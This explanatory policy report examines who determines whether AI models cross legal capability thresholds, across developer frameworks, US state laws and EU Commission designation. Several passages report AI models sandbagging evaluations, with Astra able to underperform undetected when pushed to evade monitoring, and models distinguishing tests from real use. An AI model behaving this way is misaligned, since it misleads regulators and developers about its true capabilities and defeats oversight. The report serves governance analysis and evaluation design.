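# Who decides that an AI model has crossed a legal capability threshold

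## What a capability trigger is and what has to be decided

A capability trigger is a level of ability that, once an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it, imposes legal duties on the company that built the model. The ability may be narrow, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, or general, such as performing as well as the best existing models. The duties can range from publishing a summary of test results to adding safeguards before release. In every case, somebody has to make a formal finding, called a determination, of whether a particular model has reached the level. Lawmakers have so far given this job to quite different people.

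The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, contains a general capability trigger. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many sorts of task) belongs to a stricter legal class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, a definition repeated in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. The trigger therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that would have met it comfortably in 2024 may fall short in 2026.

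### Triggers and their proxies

Lawmakers have been reluctant to rely on capability alone. They have supplemented or replaced it with a proxy threshold, an easily measured quantity that stands in for capability. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's is ten times higher, at 10^26, and the count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as the original training run, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate (2026) adopted the same figure and counting method. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a common template, with the heavier duties in each falling on developers whose annual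 revenue exceeds $500 million.

The EU treats the figure as evidence of capability, while the three states use it to define a "frontier model". In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its developer rebuts the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it. In the three states, a general-purpose model is a frontier model only if it is above 10^26, regardless of how capable or dangerous it is. State law addresses capability only at a later point, when large developers must set their own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, publish them in a framework, and comply with that framework.

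Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate how much it will use before training begins and calculate the figure afterwards from records of which chips ran and for how long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of California's governor, lists three practical properties of a threshold: how early anyone can know whether a model meets it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does very well on timing and fairly well on measurement. Its advantage on outside checking is smaller than it looks, because an outsider needs some view of the computing resources the developer used, while an outsider with access to the model can sometimes repeat a capability test. From January 2027, the California legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to weigh all three properties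 each year when it recommends whether to update the definitions.

Compute is an imperfect trigger because the concern is what a model can do, not how much computation it used. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure. The paper argues that the model still gives real help at certain stages of developing a biological weapon, and that the Commission could designate it on that ground. Developers can also reach high capability while staying below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model runs. The last, called inference-time scaling, has become a main source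 of improvement, but none of the regimes the paper surveys attaches a duty to it.

The proxy also errs by including models that are not among the most advanced. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, trained with at least 10^25 operations by June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the 33 probably did not all match the most advanced models of mid-2025.

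For these reasons, much of the literature gives compute a modest role. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and capability as the key trigger for additional safety measures. The California working group likewise concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone. If that is right, a filter only postpones the difficult question, because someone still has to examine the models it catches, and preferably a few that it does not.

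### How anyone measures a capability

A capability evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do. In a simple evaluation, the tester asks the model several hundred questions with known answers and counts the correct ones. A standard set of such questions is called a benchmark. In more elaborate evaluations, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps to try to break into a simulated company network, or specialists judge whether its advice would get a novice past the difficult stages of a laboratory procedure.

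Unlike the result of an ordinary product test, a model's performance depends on how testers ask for it. American law limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory can measure lead by an agreed method. But the same model may fail a task when given a bare instruction and complete it when given a better prompt, a web browser, a way of keeping notes and ten attempts. Elicitation is the effort and tools testers use to draw out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that good elicitation helps testers avoid underestimating a model.

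*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models, in which elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than moving from one version of a model to the next. Results also depend on how much computation testers allow, which they usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In one set of experiments, the AI Security Institute capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models on equal terms, and acknowledged that the cap artificially lowered success rates. In its simulated network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

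The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, agents used thousands of tokens on a job that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour's job and billions on a week's job. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks, which are often the ones a regulator would care about. On a benchmark of medical questions, however, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget, so a larger budget would have revealed nothing more.

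The AI Security Institute advises treating capability as a curve that rises with the computation available, and regards a score as a lower bound if the curve is still climbing when the test stops. A failure is therefore weaker evidence for a legal determination than a genuine success, because it shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions, with that budget, for those testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) have since found, in the *International AI Safety Report*, that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Scores can also overstate capability, e.g. when the questions of a public benchmark have leaked into the training data.

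### From a test to a duty

Going from a test to a legal duty takes four steps. Someone measures the model, someone interprets the result by deciding what the scores imply about the capability named in the law, and someone makes the legal finding, or determination. The duty then takes effect, either at once or after a delay. Different bodies may handle different steps, but sometimes one body handles them all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an older policy of the AI company Anthropic, under which the company handled every step itself. It tested its own model and compiled a report on the model's capabilities, its chief executive and a designated officer made the "ultimate determination", and it applied its own safeguards. The board and a separate trust received the decision before the company went ahead.

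*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the European Commission's research service, divides the assessment into separate steps. Each model would be run on benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many overlapping scores into a few underlying dimensions, would supply a weight for each benchmark. The model's weighted total would then be compared with that of a reference model. A model that did badly on individual benchmarks would drop out early, which avoids running the full set.

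In this scheme, an expert group could choose the benchmarks, and developers could run them on their own models if the enforcement authority published the procedure. The authority would choose the reference model, and Hobbhahn and colleagues say this choice rests on legal, policy and risk considerations. They used GPT-4o for illustration, which leading systems have long since overtaken, and they recommend revising the whole scheme every six months. Whoever picks the reference model has a great deal of power over the outcome without testing anything. Running the tests also gives a developer power over the outcome, because it can make its model underperform on purpose to stay out of the class. The proposal includes countermeasures against this practice, known as sandbagging.

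Tests don't always settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To decide whether such a result crosses a threshold, somebody has to judge how much help is meaningful and how much doubt is tolerable. Other industries have a firmer basis for such judgements. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable for a rule like that. They suggest using ideas about acceptable risk to help set capability thresholds, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to say what is acceptable. *Bounding the Black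 Box* (2026) reports that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

People who accept a model's test scores can still disagree about its legal classification, and further testing would not settle a disagreement about what the law requires. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the AI Act as placing a model in the stricter class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with Article 51, under which any one of the listed conditions is enough, and with recital 111, which treats high-impact capabilities as themselves a ground for considering that a model presents systemic risk.

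A duty can also take effect later than the finding that triggers it. In Illinois, the duty to undergo an annual independent audit begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

### The two ways of getting it wrong

A determination can miss a dangerous model, which then goes into use without the safeguards the law intended. It can also wrongly flag a harmless model, whose developer then pays for tests and reports and faces delays that protect nobody. A miss mostly harms the public, including people who never used the model, while a false alarm harms the developer and customers who wait longer or pay more.

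For any given test, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A lower compute figure or passing score catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, which costs money. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". In another study for the Commission, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) set out the option of reserving rigorous, costly safety tests for models that have passed an earlier capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. This works only if the earlier threshold is low, because a model that falls below it may never be rigorously tested.

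Which error is worse also depends on the duty that the trigger imposes. If a company must publish a report, a false alarm is only a nuisance, so the decider can act quickly and be over-inclusive. If the company must hold back a product, a mistaken finding may erase its lead over competitors, and the case for careful procedure is much stronger. Bengio and colleagues describe the same tension in AI policy as a whole, where acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

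### Who might decide

Four kinds of decider appear in current laws and proposals:

- The developer can judge its own model, which is self-assessment.
- A public authority can make a formal decision, or designation, as the European Commission may under the AI Act and as the director of the US National Security Agency may for models that meet a classified threshold of cyber capability.
- An outside body that a public authority has accredited can make or attest the finding, which is certification.
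- A panel of independent experts can make the determination or, as in the EU, send the authority a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk.

Certification is the least developed of these in AI law. As *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the Illinois statute requires an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance, which is different from deciding whether a model has crossed a trigger.

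The choice of decider depends largely on information and conflicts of interest. The developer knows the most about the model but also has the most to lose from an adverse finding. The California working group pointed to an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders need deep and secure access to non-public information before their conclusions are worth much. Speed also matters, because models change within weeks and a correct finding about a superseded version is of little use. Fairness means that the developer knows the standard in advance, sees any adverse evidence and can respond. The last criterion is how a decider handles uncertainty, such as when a model fell short on a test for a dangerous capability but its scores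 were still rising.

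## Assessment by the developer itself

Developers make most capability determinations today, partly because they began before any law required it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, sets a level for each, and describes what the company will do when a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework. American state law has since built on these frameworks, so a company's own threshold can now have legal consequences.

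### How a developer reaches a finding

The developer first writes the threshold, and some thresholds leave a lot to judgement. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for cyber attacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

Other thresholds are more quantitative. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two such years into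 one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Someone at Anthropic must still judge whether AI caused the acceleration or the company simply hired more people and bought more chips.

A developer that sets its own capability threshold can also change it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of them revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to the company's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

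The developer also chooses the tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The alert is meant to come before a model could reach the critical level between two assessments. When a model triggers an alert, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. Google also decides whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment.

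Running and scoring the tests also involves choices that can look purely technical. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The company had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test might mean that the model couldn't do the task or only that it wouldn't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which makes the test more likely to find the capability. A developer that counted them as failures would have got a lower score from the same answers.

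Developers also have discretion over elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's capabilities during testing. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate of the model's capabilities. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. In response, it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

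### Who signs off

All three companies make the final decision themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it, as they did under the company's older policy, based on a risk report that staff experts draft and colleagues criticise. The board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report only when the company's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

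Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in the company and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. But Anthropic decides whether the model has passed the threshold, so the review is mandatory only if the company itself finds that it has. The trust can request a review in other cases.

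Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability levels. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

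Google discloses less about who decides. Its framework allows an external release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but does not name that function. In an update on its AI responsibility work, Google (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, alongside a council that includes senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises it for still relying on internal judgement.

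The companies also differ in what a positive finding commits them to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a policy the company can change at any time depends on trust.

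### The precautionary findings of 2025

In 2025 all three companies added safeguards based on inconclusive tests. Anthropic did so in May, when it applied a set of protections called ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. These combined tighter security around the model with filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not determined that the model needed these protections, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

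In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, as having High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional precautions after the model reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google had not concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

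No public authority had ordered these steps. They show that developers will sometimes treat a threshold as crossed when they are unsure, but the same discretion lets them treat it as not crossed. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in its policy. In the same statement, it admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

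### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI has since made a more serious finding. A model reaches the company's Critical level for cyber security if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

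OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. The night before, after a few days of tests, the company had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

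Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced that doubt with a finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from ordinary user to full control of a hardened operating system.

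The same document announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch two days later.

Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it was not able to successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

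OpenAI's experts had reported success against hardened targets, and the threshold does not specify how much protection makes a system "hardened" or how many systems count as "many". OpenAI could have made a reasonable argument for a lower rating based on Irregular's result. It chose the higher rating, and gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a supporting test of both models on 1 December 2026. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review it. The network had separate corporate, management and research domains. The models started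 with a connection to the network but no login details, and their only instruction was to take over the Windows systems in the research domain.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

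GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the institute's earlier cap of 2.5 million. The institute would almost certainly have recorded failures under that cap, and a developer looking for a reassuring result could have cited them.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results bear most directly on the second route to that rating, which is carrying out an attack from start to finish given only a general goal. They are also consistent with OpenAI's earlier decision to rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical. The evidence is limited because AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, and one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first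 breaking into the outer machines, so the network was somewhat less hardened than its designers intended.

### What a state can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks like these and follow them. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from 1 January 2027, but its usual deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

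The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the California law. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies ways to check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

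California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer publishes no framework, makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. But the attorney general cannot replace the developer's threshold with a lower one or its test with a harder one. A company that sets an easy test, follows it and reports the result honestly has complied with the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a developer counts as large.

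This arrangement encourages companies to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. It also gives them a reason to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic states that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk and that the company handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so breaking the better-known policy would not necessarily break the law.

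A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, showed how hard such a framework can be to enforce. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cyber security. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required at that level against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage.

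OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work autonomously over long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the latter. The two sides agreed on the cyber rating but disagreed about whether that rating alone required the safeguards. OpenAI's defence relied on its own reading of a framework it had written and on its own assessment of the model's autonomy, and an authority challenging the company would have had to contest both.

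How much a state can enforce therefore depends on how well companies write their frameworks, and independent raters have given them low scores. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards.

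Governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the best available practice (75%). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The researchers found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

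### Better information and an interest in the answer

Some thresholds are almost impossible for anyone but the developer to assess. An outsider could not easily tell whether a model could replace Anthropic's research staff, and Google plans to use information about its own research progress to judge how much AI is speeding up its work. Developers also assess models quickly. OpenAI made its precautionary finding on Astra within days of the tests, while AISI spent five months building its network, which two models then solved on first use.

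The Astra rating is good evidence that a developer will sometimes conclude that its own model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. But the finding restricted the company less than it might have, because OpenAI also decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. A developer that expected a positive finding to keep its model off the market for a year would have a much stronger reason to stop testing early or to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor.

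Competition can influence the decision too. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and less protected. The SaferAI researchers warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, as each company points to the others.

A developer can also change its internal checks without outside approval. In August 2026, the month it reported its first doubts about Astra, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that had monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. This comes from an AI-generated summary, the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), which also mentions concerns that the change would weaken oversight.

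Honest developers can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety overview reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI had mostly seen such evasion when it instructed the model to attempt it. If a future model did this without being instructed to, its developer could unknowingly report that the model was below a threshold it had crossed.

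Outside testing helps with all of these problems, but so far it has largely depended on the developer's consent. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, from 10 to 13 November. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena notes, although its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, such as how to score a refusal, and require developers to explain each one. Regulators could then compare companies and challenge the outliers, but developers would still make the judgement calls.

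Anthropic, which does not defend self-assessment as a permanent arrangement, writes in its policy that the best system is likely one in which third parties decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is adequate.

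## Designation by the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a company first assesses its own model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, makes the final decision, subject to the courts, on which models belong to the more strictly regulated class of models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office carries out this work, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* explains that any mention of the Office in the Act legally means the Commission. The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

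Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities is automatically classified as having systemic risk, and the Commission can add models whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent. The automatic route relies on developers to notify the Commission, but the Commission can also designate models that developers have not reported or that fall below the compute threshold.

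### Notification and the Commission's reply

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer usually learns this in advance, because it plans its computing before training starts. Suppose a company begins a 90-day training run on 1 March and plans to use 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate. The model will pass the 10^25 threshold after 30 days, on 31 March, but the company knows this from the outset, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

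A developer below the compute threshold has no such date to work from. It must still notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities, so it has to decide whether the model matches the most advanced ones. To that extent, the EU also relies on self-assessment.

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer can attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the developer must persuade the Commission. If the arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to respond. If a developer does not notify the Commission, but the Commission learns of the model another way, it may designate the model itself.

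The Commission could also adjust the compute threshold or add further thresholds to keep singling out the most advanced models, according to its published questions and answers. It would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). When the threshold misses one dangerous model, designating that model should be quicker than changing the threshold.

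### The Annex XIII criteria, applied to an invented model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel. In both cases it must consider seven criteria listed in an annex to the Act and reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*.

A hypothetical general-purpose model has 60 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and is trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model needs about 4.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 60 billion × 12 trillion), less than half the threshold. The model is mediocre at science and mathematics, but its developer has trained it intensively on computer security. Working alone with ordinary hacking tools, it takes over a simulated company network in eight attempts out of ten, compared with nine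 for the best models available.

| Annex XIII criterion | The invented model | Does it favour designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 60 billion | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | 12 trillion tokens, including many expert accounts of software flaws | Size no, quality perhaps |
| Training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy | 4.3 × 10^24 operations | No |
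| Types of input and output | Text and code | Hardly either way |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Takes over the network unaided in 8 of 10 attempts | Yes, strongly |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | 3,000 business users | No presumption |
| Number of registered end-users | 150,000 | Weakly |

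The model would probably escape designation if the Commission simply counted the criteria it met. But the annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a passing score, and recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for "an overall assessment of the criteria". Parameters, data and compute are useful mainly for estimating what a model can do, so the Commission would have little reason to prefer that estimate to a good test result. The Commission's questions and answers list capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as examples of the criteria, but not the model's size.

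The developer's best reply would be that the most advanced models are advanced at nearly everything, so a model that equals them in only one field does not have equivalent capabilities. Recital 111 offers some support by describing the thresholds and benchmarks as predictors of a model's "generality" as well as its risk. The Commission could answer that Article 51 also allows designation for an equivalent impact. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security that can spread at scale, and a model that breaks into company networks could cause such harm even if it cannot do chemistry. The Commission's argument seems stronger, although the wording leaves room for a court to disagree.

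The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* quotes the definition, which requires a model to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. If a developer removed every capability except hacking from a model, the Commission could not designate the result, even if it was more dangerous than the original. Similarly, anyone who wants the Commission to designate the protein-design model ESM3 must first show that it is general-purpose.

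### The public list and reassessment

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The list lets companies that build products on these models see which suppliers have the heavier duties. It would also help outsiders notice omissions. For example, a researcher who knew that our invented model matched a listed one at hacking could ask why the invented model was not on the list.

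A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

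New reasons may arise without any change to the model, because the capability level that triggers designation rises as the most advanced models improve. If next year's best models broke into much harder networks, the invented model's eight out of ten on the old network would no longer put it near the front. Six months is therefore a long wait for a developer whose product ages quickly. However, the Commission could refuse to lift the designation because the existence of a better model does not make the older one less able to attack a hospital.

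### How the Commission gets its information

Developers have had to follow the notification procedure since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to investigate and penalise them only a year later. Its three main powers build on one another in practice.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the technical documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model must keep, the additional records on systemic-risk models, and any other information necessary to assess compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

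If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code or to the model itself, through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) or other technical means. Testing through an ordinary public API would measure the model together with its refusals and filters. To find out what the model itself can do, testers would need a version with the safeguards removed, like the one Britain's AISI used for Astra. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include such a version.

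Article 92 is less clear about testing a model to decide whether to designate it. It allows an evaluation on two grounds. The first is to check a developer's compliance with the Act when the developer's documents leave the matter unresolved. The second is to investigate the systemic risks of "models with systemic risk", which suggests models already in the class. For the invented model, the Commission would probably have to use the first ground and argue that it was checking whether the developer should have notified. It would then have to ask for documents before running any tests. It could avoid this step by relying on public test results, if there were any.

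*Article 93* lets the European Commission require a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall has to meet only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. This is odd because a recall is much harsher, though the Commission would struggle to defend one as proportionate without similar evidence.

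The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it uses any of these powers. During that dialogue, the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter (Article 93, ai-act-law.eu). A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

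### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, did not change Articles 51, 52 or 91 to 93, or Annex XIII. Its new investigative powers concern AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

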